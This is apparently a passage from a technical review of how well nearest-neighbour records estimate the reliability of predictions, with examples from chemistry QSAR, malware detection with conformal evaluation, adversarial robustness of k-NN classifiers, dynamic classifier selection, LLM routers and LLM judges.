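Similarity between molecules usually means *Tanimoto similarity*. A program lists the structural fragments in two molecules, then divides the number they share by the number found in at least one of them. If the molecules have 40 and 50 fragments and share 30, their similarity is 30/60, or 0.5.

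The domain is often defined by a simple cut-off. *QSAR-Guided Virtual Screening and Molecular Dynamics Reveal Olaparib as a Repurposing Lead* searched for existing drugs that might keep a protein from clumping. It counted a molecule as inside the domain if its similarity to any training molecule was above 0.40. For models that used a 768-number embedding, the limit was a mean distance of 0.367 to the five nearest training molecules, which is two standard deviations above the average for the training molecules. ExNCDIA sets the limit at the outermost training molecule, so one odd training example can widen the domain for every new molecule.

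These scores all measure distance, so they don't show whether a molecule is close to the boundary between the classes. *PROFIS*, a method for designing new molecules, treats closeness to that boundary as a separate reason for doubt. A cut-off also doesn't show how large the errors are on either side of it. We can learn that only from molecules whose properties are known.

Sheridan, Feuston and colleagues (2004), in *Similarity to Molecules in the Training Set Is a Good Discriminator*, made that comparison with 20 sets of activity data from their own company. Using cross-validation, they found two useful measures for estimating the typical error (the root-mean-square difference between predicted and observed activity). These were the similarity to the nearest training molecule and the number of training molecules above a similarity cut-off. Predictions were best when either was high. The trend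 held whichever modelling method or description of the molecules they used. It was clear for training sets of closely related molecules but weaker for many of the diverse ones.

In that study, the similarity measure didn't have to use the same description of the molecule as the model. This agrees with the image results where neighbours helped most in an embedding from another model. The trend also seemed stronger in datasets where similar structures more often had similar activities. That similarity in activity is the smoothness assumption from the theory, and chemists can check it on their own data before they rely on similarity.

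The recent paper *A Chemical Foundation Model Benchmark for PFAS Bioactivity Prediction* found no such trend for PFAS, a family of fluorine-based industrial chemicals. It sorted 209 compounds into quarters by their mean similarity to the five nearest training compounds and measured how well the model separated active compounds from inactive ones. The AUROC was 0.759 for the quarter most similar to the training data and 0.737 for the least similar one, and the two middle quarters scored slightly lower than either (0.724 and 0.730).

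This flat result conflicts with Sheridan and colleagues less than it seems to. The test left out whole clusters of related compounds at a time, so few test compounds had a very close neighbour, and the median similarity was about 0.45. Each quarter also holds only about 52 compounds, too few to reveal a modest trend. The benchmark comes with a warning against treating the flat result as permission to extrapolate. Of 20,793 related compounds outside the test, only 26% had a mean similarity of at least 0.4 to their five nearest training compounds, and only 12% reached 0.5. Most compounds that someone might ask about are therefore farther from the training compounds than those in the test.

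### Near-identical molecules with different properties

Chemists have long known that close neighbours can be misleading. *Exploring QSAR models for activity-cliff prediction* defines an *activity cliff* as a pair of similar compounds that differ by a small structural change but bind to a target with very different strengths. Suppose the five training molecules nearest to a new one all have a similarity of 0.8 to it and values near 2.0 on some scale. The model predicts 2.0, but the true value is 0. The prediction is wrong even though the distance is small, the neighbours agree with it, and the model probably did well on all five.

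Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Molecular Similarity Works*, built a test around such pairs. They split each dataset so that many cliff pairs had one molecule in the training data and the other in the test data. To give each test molecule a cliff score, they multiplied its similarity to each training molecule by the difference in property between the two, and took the largest product. They then compared the quarter of test molecules with the lowest scores to the quarter with the highest.

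The clearest results concern lipophilicity, a measure of how readily a substance dissolves in fat rather than water. The scale is logarithmic, so an error of 0.3 is a factor of 2 and an error of 0.6 is a factor of 4. Average similarity within cliff pairs ranged from 0.66 in the mildest group to 0.78 in the most severe.

| Neural network | Error, lowest cliff scores | Error, highest cliff scores | Ratio | Correlation of error with similarity |
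|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uni-Mol | 0.343 | 0.614 | 1.79 | −0.10 |
| GotenNet | 0.453 | 0.620 | 1.37 | −0.01 |
| ViSNet | 0.384 | 0.585 | 1.53 | −0.04 |
| MoleculeFormer | 0.377 | 0.669 | 1.78 | −0.10 |
| EMPP | 0.474 | 0.686 | 1.46 | −0.11 |

A negative correlation in the last column means that errors were smaller for molecules with a more similar training molecule. All five correlations are close to zero, so similarity would have been almost useless for ranking these predictions by error. But the split was designed to include cliffs, where similarity fails, so the test doesn't measure how often a chemist would encounter them.

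The cliff score can't serve as a warning either, since computing it requires the new molecule's true property. It also predicts large errors almost by construction, because a model that copied the nearest molecule's value would make its largest errors on cliffs. The table shows that elaborate networks share some of this weakness, but the correlation between error and cliff score was only 0.11 to 0.19. For a new molecule, the best available substitute is disagreement among the neighbours' values, which can reveal a cliff already present in the training data but not one that first appears with the new molecule.

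The other datasets provide weaker evidence. The ratios were 1.07 to 1.39 on solubility, and 0.72 to 1.25 on a set with only 67 test molecules. Hu and colleagues also report higher errors in the top quarter for three quantum-chemical properties of small molecules, but the "cliff" pairs there had an average similarity of only 0.04 to 0.11, so the paired molecules were far from identical.

Giving molecules near cliffs more weight in training reduced the problem. On lipophilicity, the five ratios fell to between 1.12 and 1.25, and the average error fell by 7% to 11%. So part of the weakness comes from how the networks were trained, and improving the model may help more than improving the method that warns of likely errors.

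### Malware detectors and conformal evaluation

A molecule's solubility stays the same, but malware authors keep changing their programs to avoid detection. Transcend, a system from 2017, tries to notice when a malware detector's verdicts stop being trustworthy. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending TRANSCEND*, revised it and tested it on Android apps. Both use *conformal evaluation*, which borrows the p-values of conformal prediction but leaves the verdict to the detector:

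1. Run the detector on the new file and note the predicted class.
2. Compute the file's nonconformity score for that class. With a linear classifier, this can be how close the file lies to the decision boundary.
3. Take the calibration examples that belong to the predicted class and compute their scores in the same way.
4. The p-value is the share of those examples whose scores are at least as high as the new file's. In Barbero and colleagues' small illustration, five of seven examples are at least as unusual, so the p-value is 5/7, or 0.714.
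5. Accept the verdict if the p-value reaches the threshold for the predicted class. Otherwise send the file to an analyst or a further check.

To set the thresholds, a program tries thousands of random combinations on the calibration data and keeps the one that gives the best results on accepted verdicts while rejecting less than 15% of files. Each class has its own threshold because a p-value of 0.10 may be a bad sign for "harmless" but normal for "malicious".

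The original Transcend retrains the detector once for every training example, which would have taken an estimated 1.9 years of processor time on the Android data. Barbero and colleagues replaced this with versions that need less computation. One holds out a single set of examples for calibration and took 11.5 hours. Another splits the data into ten parts and trains ten detectors, each with a different part left out for calibration. It accepts a verdict if more than half of the ten detectors accept it.

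They also found a fault in the original experiment, which had simulated change over time by training on one collection of apps and testing on another. The two collections differed so much that unfamiliar files were unusually easy to spot. The new test used 232,848 harmless and 26,387 malicious apps from a single archive, dated from 2014 to 2018. They trained and calibrated the classifier on the 2014 apps and tested it on each of the following 48 months in order.

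The results are F1 scores for detecting malware, which combine the share of alarms that are right with the share of malware that the classifier flags. Each score is roughly an average over the 48 months.

| Version | All verdicts | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One calibration set, p-values | 0.440 | 0.762 | 0.000 |
| Ten detectors voting, p-values | 0.483 | 0.950 | 0.064 |
| One calibration set, probabilities | 0.405 | 0.388 | 0.426 |
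| Ten detectors voting, probabilities | 0.455 | 0.532 | 0.410 |

The difference between accepted and rejected verdicts is very large with p-values but small with the detector's own probabilities. In one version using those probabilities, the accepted verdicts were slightly worse than the full set.

The zeros in the last column show that the detector would have missed every malicious app among the rejected ones. They don't show that every rejected verdict would have been wrong, as Barbero and colleagues conclude, because F1 ignores harmless apps that the detector correctly clears. For example, if a system rejects 950 harmless apps and 50 malicious ones, and the detector would have cleared them all, the F1 is 0 even though 95% of the rejected verdicts were right.

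The share of apps rejected began near 15% and rose each year. The systems rejected about 26 apps a day on average, which is close to a fifth of all apps, since 15% would have been about 20 a day. Only a tenth of the apps were malicious, so at least half of the rejected ones must have been harmless. Barbero and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day. An average of 26 is within that limit, but it depends on the size of their sample. A company that receives 10,000 apps a day would have to deal with about 2,000 rejections.

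It's also unclear why p-values did so much better than probabilities. If closeness to the boundary is the nonconformity score, then among files with the same verdict, a file farther from the boundary never has a lower p-value. A probability computed from the same distance also rises with it. With a single detector, both therefore put these files in the same order, apart from ties, and any threshold on one has an equivalent on the other. The difference must come from where the calibration placed the thresholds, or from other differences in the set-up. (The detectors in the probability runs also did slightly worse before any rejection.)

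The Android result is therefore better evidence for calibrating a separate threshold for each class than for looking at neighbours. Barbero and colleagues list the share of neighbours from the other class as a possible nonconformity score, but their tests on Windows programs and PDF files, like the Android test, used the detectors' own outputs. Probabilities worked much better on the PDF files, which spanned only five weeks and changed little, than on the Android apps, but the p-values still worked better.

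### When the anchors grow old

Rejection slowed the decline on the Android data but didn't stop it. In the version with one calibration set, the F1 of accepted verdicts stayed above 0.8 for about two years, which Barbero and colleagues describe as doubling the detector's useful life. Any estimate based on the 2014 examples, including local accuracy, would have the same problem, because those examples only show where the detector was right on apps from 2014.

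A rising share of rejections is a useful sign that the classifier is ageing, because nobody has to label new files to measure it. However, the share can stay flat under concept change, because the new files look like the old ones.

Fresh labels are the remedy, and their source matters. Barbero and colleagues also tested DroidEvolver, a detector that updates itself by treating its own verdicts as correct labels. This kept its performance fairly stable for most of a two-year test, but in the last four months wrong labels accumulated and made later labels worse. Its check for unusual apps compared each app with a small buffer of earlier ones. The check rejected more correct verdicts than it kept, probably because the buffer was too small to represent the full range of apps.

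Labels from analysts avoid the feedback, but analysts mostly see rejected files. If only those files become anchors, the record for accepted files never changes, and failures there can go unnoticed indefinitely. Analysts should therefore also label a random sample of accepted files.

Old anchors can also count for less. Suppose an anchor loses half its weight every six months. Of a file's ten nearest anchors, eight are two years old and the scanner was right on all of them. The other two are from this month, and it was right on one. The unweighted local accuracy is 0.90. With the weights, each old anchor counts for 1/16, and the estimate is

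$$\frac{8 \cdot \tfrac{1}{16} + 1}{8 \cdot \tfrac{1}{16} + 2} = \frac{1.5}{2.5} = 0.60 .$$

But the effective sample size falls from ten anchors to about three. A faster decay makes the estimate respond sooner to changes but also makes it noisier. The right rate depends on how quickly the inputs change, and one can choose it by estimating each month's accuracy from earlier months only.

In chemistry, new labels seem to matter for only a small share of cases. Sheridan (2022), in *Stability of Prediction in Production ADMET Models as a Function of Version*, tracked ten years of updates to six models of how the body handles a drug. Predictions for most molecules stayed similar across all versions. Predictions for a small minority changed substantially over a few versions, and most of those became more accurate. Since the properties don't change, the updates only had to fill gaps in the training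 data. Updates to malware detectors also have to replace outdated examples, so they are probably needed more often.

### What field data add, and what they mix together

Splitting data by date removes an advantage that a random split gives, because the detector has to judge new versions of a malware family using only older examples as anchors. Time-ordered data also show how the burden of rejecting inputs grows over the years, which a benchmark with a fixed mix of inputs can't show.

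But they don't show why a detector got worse. Barbero and colleagues distinguish covariate shift, concept change and a change in malware's share of all files. They say it can be extremely difficult to determine how much of the error each causes, and they follow the custom in computer security of calling all three "concept drift". Data collection can also change, and they attribute a sudden drop in the last three months to the archive having gathered fewer apps.

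The labels are another weak point. In the test on Windows programs, a file counted as malicious if at least 40 antivirus programs flagged it. The malicious examples therefore leave out malware that most antivirus programs missed, which is the malware for which a warning would be most valuable.

In chemistry, closeness is also confounded with other factors. A molecule with many close neighbours often comes from a project in which chemists made dozens of variants and measured them all in the same way, and those consistent measurements may make its property easier to predict. Sheridan and colleagues' result is still enough for predicting errors within the same company, but it gives less reason to expect the same relation elsewhere.

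Fresh labels can partly separate the causes. An analyst can label new files that lie as close to the old anchors as those anchors lie to each other, then compare the detector's accuracy on the two groups. If it was right on 95% of the anchors but is right on only 80% of the matching new files, the mix of inputs can't fully explain the drop, because inputs with similar embeddings now have different outcomes. If accuracy is still 95% in matched regions but lower overall, the new mix is probably the cause. A sample of 200 files is enough to tell 80% from 95%.

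### When the sender chooses the input

An ordinary harmless file is close to harmless anchors because it shares most of their features, but a hostile file may be close to them because its sender designed it to be. This is easier than one might expect, since a change that a person would barely notice can move an input a long way in the embedding.

The anchors' record then comes from the wrong population. Suppose that in a normal month, 1,000 harmless and 10 malicious files fall near a group of harmless anchors, and the scanner clears them all. It is right on 99% of them. Then a sender learns how to get malicious files into that region and submits 500. The scanner is now right on only 1,000 of 1,510 files, or 66%, but the local accuracy estimated from the anchors is still near 0.99, and the distances to them are still small. In terms of the embedding, this is a concept change, deliberately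 aimed at the places where the scanner looks most reliable.

Papernot and McDaniel hoped that Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, which looks up neighbours at every layer of a network, would give hostile inputs low credibility. Their own test against an adversary who knew about the method was encouraging. *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019) repeated the evaluation with a stronger adversary, who knew the network, the training examples and the calibration set. It used 9,250 test images of handwritten digits from MNIST, with pixel brightness on a scale from 0 to 1.

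| Largest permitted change per pixel | Accuracy | Altered images with credibility above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | – |
| 0.2 | 17.4% | 28% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 43% |

Against the earlier, weaker adversary, accuracy at a limit of 0.2 was still 88.9%. Credibility fell for most of the altered images, and Sitawarin and Wagner consider it a more robust warning than a network's ordinary confidence. But a credibility cut-off of 0.1 let through more than a quarter of the altered images and lowered accuracy on unaltered ones to 91.2%, presumably because rejected images count as errors. The adversary hadn't tried to raise credibility, and one that did would probably get more altered images through.

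A plain vote among neighbours in the raw pixels was more robust under the 0.2 limit, where its accuracy fell only from 95.7% to 85.1%. This suggests that the network's embedding was the weak point. But when the limit applied to the total change instead of the change per pixel, the plain vote's accuracy fell to about 10%, although this took much larger changes than for Deep k-Nearest Neighbors.

Sitawarin and Wagner acknowledge that such limits may not match what people notice or what real adversaries do. Some altered digits look like a different digit, so a person might label them the same way the classifier did. Real adversaries usually know less about the system than this adversary did, but they aren't restricted to small changes. For example, a malware author can rewrite a whole program as long as it still works.

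Wang, Chen and Hero (2021) built a two-part defence in *Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors*. They trained the network on altered images as well as ordinary ones, and they added altered training images, with correct labels, to the anchors. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, where each colour value could change by up to 8 steps out of 255.

| Method | Ordinary images | Altered images |
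|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 92.2% | 0.06% |
| Deep k-Nearest Neighbors | 91.8% | 0.06% |
| The same, with altered anchors added | 86.0% | 13.1% |
| Network trained on altered images | 85.6% | 31.6% |
| That network with ordinary anchors | 79.9% | 46.7% |
| That network with both kinds of anchor | 78.4% | 50.5% |

Changing the training helped much more than changing the anchors. The neighbours also appear to contribute, since accuracy on altered images was 31.6% with the retrained network alone and 46.7% with neighbours. However, Wang and colleagues used a single standard test, which targets the network's output rather than the vote among neighbours. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors also looked strong until someone tested it with an attack designed for it, so 50.5% is best read as an upper limit.

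The defence also raises the error rate on ordinary images from 8% to 22%. The defended system therefore makes fewer errors overall only when more than about 21% of inputs are hostile. Few systems face that many, but a hostile input that gets through often does far more damage than an ordinary error. If it does ten times as much, the defence reduces total damage once more than about 2.6% of inputs are hostile.

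## Choosing among classifiers, judges or models by their record on similar examples

Low local accuracy is a reason to distrust a classifier's verdict, but it doesn't provide a better one. Someone with several classifiers can compare their accuracy on the new input's neighbours and use the most accurate one. This is called dynamic classifier selection, and it was the original use of local accuracy. Developers now choose among language models in much the same way.

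### Three rules and one file

Woods and colleagues proposed two of the standard rules in 1997. Overall Local Accuracy picks the classifier that was right on the most neighbours. Local Class Accuracy scores each classifier by the share it got right among the neighbours to which it gave the same label as the new input. A later rule, KNORA-Eliminate (short for "k-nearest oracles"), keeps only the classifiers that were right on every neighbour and combines their votes. If none qualifies, it drops the farthest neighbour and tries again.

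Suppose three malware scanners have each judged the seven stored files nearest to a new one:

| File, nearest first | Correct label | Scanner A | Scanner B | Scanner C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Malicious | Harmless | Malicious | Malicious |
| 2 | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | Malicious |
| 3 | Malicious | Malicious | Malicious | Malicious |
| 4 | Malicious | Malicious | Harmless | Malicious |
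| 5 | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | Malicious |
| 6 | Malicious | Malicious | Harmless | Malicious |
| 7 | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | Malicious |
| New file | Unknown | Harmless | Malicious | Malicious |

A was right on six of the seven files, B on five and C on four, so Overall Local Accuracy picks A, which clears the new file. Local Class Accuracy picks B, which flags the new file, because B flagged two of the stored files and was right about both, while A cleared four and was right about three, and C flagged all seven and was right about four. KNORA-Eliminate also picks B, because B is right on the three nearest files, while A fails on the nearest and C fails on the second nearest.

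None of these choices rests on much evidence. B's perfect record in flagging files is based on only two files, and its Wilson interval runs from 0.34 to 1. If file 1 were mislabelled and actually harmless, A would have been right on all seven files, and all three rules would pick A.

META-DES replaces the fixed rule with a learned one. Cruz, Sabourin and Cavalcanti (2018), in *On Meta-Learning for Dynamic Ensemble Selection*, describe an early version. For each classifier and each input, it collects five kinds of information:

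- whether the classifier was right on each of the seven nearest neighbours
- the probability it gave to the correct label of each neighbour
- its overall local accuracy
- whether it was right on the five stored examples that drew the most similar pattern of verdicts from the whole pool of classifiers
- how far the new input lies from its decision boundary

A small neural network, the selector, learns from these to predict whether the classifier will be right. It trains only on inputs about which the pool disagrees. The vote then includes only the classifiers that the selector predicts will be right.

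The selector is close to a reliability estimate, so its own accuracy matters. Over 11 datasets, its accuracy ranged from 69% on liver disorders to 98% on breast tumours. But a selector that always predicted "right" would score as high as the classifiers' average accuracy, so without that baseline the figures don't show how much the selector learned. When Cruz and colleagues trained the selector on one dataset and used it on another, it was less accurate on all 11. On sonar signals, the whole system's accuracy fell from 80% to 53%. The kind of record that suggests a classifier is right evidently differs between problems, so a selector needs labelled examples from the problem it will be used on.

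### Why not simply let the neighbours vote?

All these rules need labelled neighbours, and a plain vote among those neighbours' labels would be simpler, so Cruz and colleagues compared 18 selection methods with that vote on 30 datasets. The methods selected from a pool of 100 simple linear classifiers, each trained on a different random sample of the training data. The vote could use the same labelled data as the selection methods, including the data used to train the classifiers.

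| Method | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Vote of seven neighbours | 77.4% |
| Local Class Accuracy | 79.6% |
| Overall Local Accuracy | 79.9% |
| KNORA-Eliminate | 80.4% |
| KNORA-Union | 81.7% |
| META-DES | 83.2% |

KNORA-Union gives every classifier one vote for each neighbour on which it was right. For the new file above, A would have six votes for "harmless", and B and C together nine for "malicious".

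Of the 18 methods, 17 had a higher mean accuracy than the vote. The eight best all selected a group of classifiers instead of a single one, perhaps because seven examples are too few to identify the best classifier.

As in the earlier example of an outvoted input, the advantage came from inputs near the boundary between classes. For every hard input that a selection method got right, Cruz and colleagues found at least one classifier in the pool whose boundary ran through the neighbourhood. They suggest using the plain vote on easy inputs and selection on hard ones. But they measured hardness by how many neighbours disagreed with the input's correct label, which we don't know for a new input. We would have to use how evenly the neighbours' labels are split instead, and that would class a hard input as easy if its neighbours all shared a label that was wrong for it.

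The comparison also leaves out an obvious baseline, a vote of all 100 classifiers with no selection. Without it, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from selecting well and how much from having 100 trained classifiers.

### What noise in the neighbourhood does

*A Method For Dynamic Ensemble Selection Based on a Filter* (Cruz, Cavalcanti and Ren, 2018) does include this rival, and reports a much smaller benefit from selection. The experiment used ten linear classifiers and seven neighbours on nine datasets. The oracle in the table is an imaginary selector that always picks a correct classifier if there is one.

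| Dataset | Neighbour vote | KNORA-Eliminate | Vote of all ten | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana (artificial) | 90.3% | 88.8% | 81.4% | 94.8% |
| Lithuanian (artificial) | 91.0% | 88.8% | 82.3% | 98.4% |
| Liver disorders | 65.8% | 63.9% | 62.8% | 90.1% |
| Diabetes (Pima) | 73.1% | 73.2% | 73.3% | 95.1% |
| Vehicle outlines | 72.4% | 81.2% | 82.2% | 96.8% |
| Handwritten digits | 86.0% | 79.3% | 81.5% | 91.8% |
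| Image segments | 85.7% | 59.1% | 65.3% | 90.0% |

KNORA-Eliminate beat the vote of all ten classifiers on four datasets and lost on five, counting the two datasets not shown. Its large gains were on the two artificial datasets, which have only two measurements per example and curved class boundaries. Choosing a different linear classifier in each region makes it possible to follow a curve, which a single one can't do. With only two measurements, the seven neighbours are also likely to be close to the input.

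Cruz and colleagues argue that the quality of the neighbourhood limits selection, since KNORA-Eliminate scored about as well as the neighbour vote on most datasets. This is suggestive, but selection can beat the vote, as it did by nine points on vehicle outlines. On image segments, selection scored 27 points lower than the vote.

Their more direct evidence comes from keeping likely noise out of the neighbourhoods. They first remove each stored example whose label disagrees with its neighbours' vote. They then divide the distance from the new input to each remaining example by that example's distance to the nearest example of another class. If an example is 0.3 away from the input and 0.1 from the nearest example of another class, its adjusted distance is 3. If another is 0.5 away and 1.0 from the nearest example of another class, its adjusted distance is 0.5, so it is now treated as much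 the closer of the two. The adjustment favours examples from the interior of a class over those on its edge, which are more likely to be noise.

With these changes, accuracy was significantly higher on five of the nine datasets, and on diabetes it rose from 73.2% to as much as 76.0%. The filter is sensitive to its settings, though. On image segments, accuracy was 89% when the filter used one neighbour and 64% when it used three. On the handwritten digits, the adjusted distance worked better without the filter.

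The filter is risky to use when estimating reliability. It removes examples that lie near class boundaries or have unusual labels, and classifiers make many of their mistakes on these examples. Removing them may not change how the classifiers rank, but it raises the measured local accuracy of every classifier, which makes the estimates too optimistic.

### Sending questions to language models

Companies that offer several language models face a similar choice for each question, because models differ in price and in what they are good at. A program that makes this choice is called a router. The nearest-neighbour version works like this:

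1. Collect past questions and record how well each model answered them and what each answer cost.
2. Turn the new question into an embedding and find the $k$ most similar past questions.
3. For each model $m$, average its scores and costs on those questions to get $\hat s(x, m)$ and $\hat c(x, m)$.
4. Pick the model with the highest $\hat s(x,m) - \lambda\,\hat c(x,m)$, where $\lambda$ says how much quality the user will give up to save money.

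If the scores are simply right or wrong, $\hat s$ is the local accuracy of each model.

*Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing* (Li, 2025) compared this method with several learned routers, some of them elaborate. Each score is the area under a curve of quality against cost as $\lambda$ varies, on a scale up to 100, and is unrelated to AUROC. The second column averages ten text benchmarks. The last three columns come from RouterBench, a collection of question sets. Li trained each router on one set and tested it on the same set or a different one.

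| Router | Ten text benchmarks | Same question set | Different set | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 40.4 | – | – | – |
| 10 neighbours | 49.2 | 73.5 | 70.4 | 3.1 |
| 100 neighbours | 52.7 | 76.5 | 73.9 | 2.6 |
| Linear regression | 53.1 | 77.0 | 73.7 | 3.3 |
| Linear, with learned model embeddings | 52.7 | 76.6 | 70.0 | 6.7 |
| Neural network | 51.7 | 76.5 | 72.2 | 4.2 |
| Neural network, with learned model embeddings | 52.9 | 76.8 | 71.5 | 5.3 |
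| Graph network, 100 neighbours | 51.8 | 76.2 | 72.4 | 3.8 |
| Oracle | 64.9 | – | – | – |

Three learned routers averaged slightly higher than 100 neighbours, and plain linear regression had the highest average of all. The paper's subtitle says that simple neighbours beat complex learned routers, which is true of the most complex ones, but a fairer conclusion is that complexity did not help. Neighbours and linear regression both covered about half the distance from random choice to the oracle. Neighbours did have the best average on benchmarks that combine images and text (72.1, against 71.7 for linear regression).

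The number of neighbours mattered more than the type of router. On one benchmark, routing with ten neighbours scored 39.7, below the 42.0 for choosing at random, and routing with 100 neighbours scored 56.2.

Neighbours lost the least when the questions changed, but their lead over linear regression on the new questions was only 0.2. Li suggests that neighbours can adapt by finding the most relevant stored examples. The router may also be defaulting to the model that is best overall, which is sensible but doesn't draw on similar examples. This would happen if none of the 100 stored questions were really similar to the new one, because their average would then be close to each model's overall record.

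Li also tested whether the same models tend to do well on similar questions. For pairs of questions, he measured how well the models' scores on one correlated with their scores on the other. This agreement fell as the questions grew further apart, and its correlation with distance was −0.82 on one set of questions and −0.88 on another. But he first grouped the pairs by distance and averaged within each group, which removes most of the scatter. The correlations show that the trend exists, but distance may predict very little about the agreement between a single pair of questions.

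### The routing plateau

*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger comparison, covering 21 routers, five benchmarks and six ways of embedding the questions. All routers used the same training, validation and test questions. Averaged over the benchmarks, the models chosen by the best router answered correctly 77.01% of the time, and those chosen by nearest neighbours 76.95%. The top five routers on each benchmark were only 0.22 percentage points apart on average, and none of the differences among them that Lu and colleagues could test was statistically significant.

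Yet the best configurations were 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. Routing can also gain very little over using one good model. The oracle's smallest lead over the best single model on any benchmark was 11.4 points, so the best router there could have beaten that model by at most 0.8 points. On EmbedLLM, a benchmark with 112 models, the gain was probably about seven points.

To find out what the routers had learned, Lu and colleagues looked at each router's predictions for each model. They measured *concordance*, which is how often the router gave the correct model the higher score, across all pairs of models in which one answered a question correctly and the other didn't. They also picked out hard questions, which only a few models answered correctly (at most three out of nine, for instance).

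| Benchmark | Concordance: neighbours | Concordance: 11 other routers | Hard questions: neighbours | Hard questions: typical trained router | Hard questions: random choice, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 0.768 | 0.762–0.772 | 48% | 49% | 27% |
| CARROT/SPROUT | 0.805 | 0.794–0.804 | 33% | 35% | 23% |
| R2-Bench | 0.887 | 0.874–0.887 | 48% | 48% | 30% |
| Nine-by-30k | 0.665 | 0.637–0.667 | 34% | 33% | 33% |
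| EmbedLLM | 0.680 | 0.676–0.686 | 44% | 43% | 29% |

The last column is calculated from the definition of a hard question. If at most three of nine models are right, a model chosen at random is right at most a third of the time.

Trained routers did almost no better than routers that used the neighbours' estimate, on hard questions or in general. Both kinds kept choosing the models that were strongest overall, about as often on hard questions as on all questions. Yet the correct answers to hard questions came from a much wider range of models. Depending on the benchmark, hard questions made up 9% to 43% of the questions but accounted for 53% to 81% of the shortfall from the oracle.

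The high concordance on some benchmarks doesn't contradict this, because a fixed ranking of models by overall accuracy, which ignores the question, would also put the correct model first more often than not.

Some pairs of routers chose different models for up to 70% of questions. In most of those cases, both models were right or both were wrong. When only one was right, each router had chosen it about equally often, so switching routers mostly changes which questions are answered incorrectly.

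### More questions, same embedding

To test whether the routers needed more data, Lu and colleagues enlarged the training set for one benchmark from 23,027 questions to 302,371, each with answers from nine models. They also used a larger embedding model and trained it together with eight of the routers. These changes raised the eight routers' mean accuracy by 1.24 points to 69.4%, still 13.3 points below the oracle. Nearest neighbours used the extra data and the larger embedding model without training the embedding, and gained 0.49 points to reach the same 69.4%.

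The theory predicts this when the embedding is the bottleneck, since more anchors can't separate questions that the embedding mixes together. A question's embedding records its topic and wording, but it may not record the step in a calculation at which a particular model goes wrong. Lu and colleagues suggest letting the models begin an answer and using the partial answers as additional evidence. They did not test this, and it would take more computation than reading the question alone.

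The shortfall probably overstates what any router could gain, though. Suppose nine models each have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, independently of one another. At least one of them will be right 99.8% of the time, so the oracle scores almost 100%, yet no router can do better than 50%. Lu and colleagues checked for luck by collecting ten answers from every model and counting a model as correct if most of its answers were. The oracle's score fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%. This rules out the possibility that many of the oracle's successes were lucky answers from models that are usually wrong, but it doesn't rule out the case in the example, where each model would still get a majority in 38% of tries and the oracle would score about 99%. A better ceiling would use, for each question, the success rate of the model most likely to answer it correctly, which can be estimated from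 the ten answers per model.

The results also apply only to embeddings of the question. A detector's inner layers, or an embedding of its answer, could contain information about correctness that the question lacks.

### Precedents for a language-model judge

A language model can also act as a judge that reads an instruction and two responses and picks the better one. *DA-RAC* (distance-aware reference-anchored calibration; Wu, Anand and colleagues, 2026) uses labelled neighbours to help such a judge. Its anchors, which the paper calls precedents, are earlier comparisons labelled with the response people preferred.

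For a new comparison $x$, the method finds the five precedents with the most similar instructions and gives each one a weight that falls with its distance $d_i$:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-\lambda d_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\lambda d_j}}, \qquad s(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\ell_i .$$

Here $\ell_i$ records whether the plain judge, working without precedents, agreed with people on precedent $i$, so the score $s(x)$ is a weighted local accuracy of the plain judge. With $\lambda = 1$, as in the experiments, the weights have little effect on the score. For example, if the five distances are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and the judge agreed with people on the first, second and fourth precedents, then $s(x)$ is 0.64, compared with 0.60 without weights.

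The program also puts the precedents into the judge's prompt, along with the responses that people preferred, before the judge gives its verdict on the new comparison. This judge with precedents is a different detector from the plain judge and can be right where the plain judge is wrong.

Wu and colleagues test $s(x)$ against the *plain* judge's record on the new comparisons. Their calibration results therefore don't show how far to trust the verdict that DA-RAC returns. Estimating that would require running the judge with precedents on every anchor, leaving that anchor out of the precedents, and recording whether the judge was right.

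The score is somewhat informative as an estimate for the plain judge. On 480 test comparisons, from 1,600 taken from the public collection LLMEval2, the reported Brier score is 0.173 and the calibration error is 0.084. The plain judge's labels are split 72 to 28. If that holds for the test comparisons, a constant estimate of 0.72 would give a Brier score of 0.202 and a calibration error near zero. The neighbours therefore improve the Brier score by about 14% over a constant, but their calibration is worse. Five uninformative neighbours would have raised the Brier score to about 0.24 through chance variation alone, so similar instructions seem to share some difficulty. However, if the collection contains the same instruction with several pairs of responses, part of the improvement may come from near-copies on both sides of the split.

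Two details of the score need care. Retrieval uses only the instruction, so an easy choice and a very close one get the same $s(x)$ if the instruction is the same. The direction of the score is also unclear. Wu and colleagues define $\ell_i$ as agreement with people, but they call $s(x)$ a measure of difficulty, and it falls as the distance to hard precedents grows, which suggests that a 1 marks disagreement. The Brier score is the same either way, but a user who guesses wrong would send the easy cases to human reviewers and accept the hard ones. (The description of the data has a gap too. It lists 577 easy and 223 hard precedents, which makes 800, but 70% of 1,600 is 1,120.)

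The accuracy results are more striking but harder to interpret. They come from 50 comparisons, each judged in three runs:

| Prompt | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No precedents | 70.0% | 72.7% |
| Scoring criteria and step-by-step reasoning | 74.7% | 64.0% |
| Fixed random precedents | 52.0% | 76.0% |
| Fixed diverse precedents | 64.7% | 80.7% |
| DA-RAC | 91.3% | 84.7% |

In this collection, the response that people preferred is always labelled 0, and Wu and colleagues report that a judge that always answers 0 scores 100%. The precedents come from the same collection, so every example in the prompt presumably also shows 0 as the right answer, and a judge might simply copy it. Copying can't fully explain the results, because fixed precedents would show the same pattern and they made GPT-4o mini worse. But the experiment can't distinguish better judgement from a stronger tendency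 to answer 0. Swapping the two responses in a random half of the comparisons, in both the precedents and the test, would make that possible.

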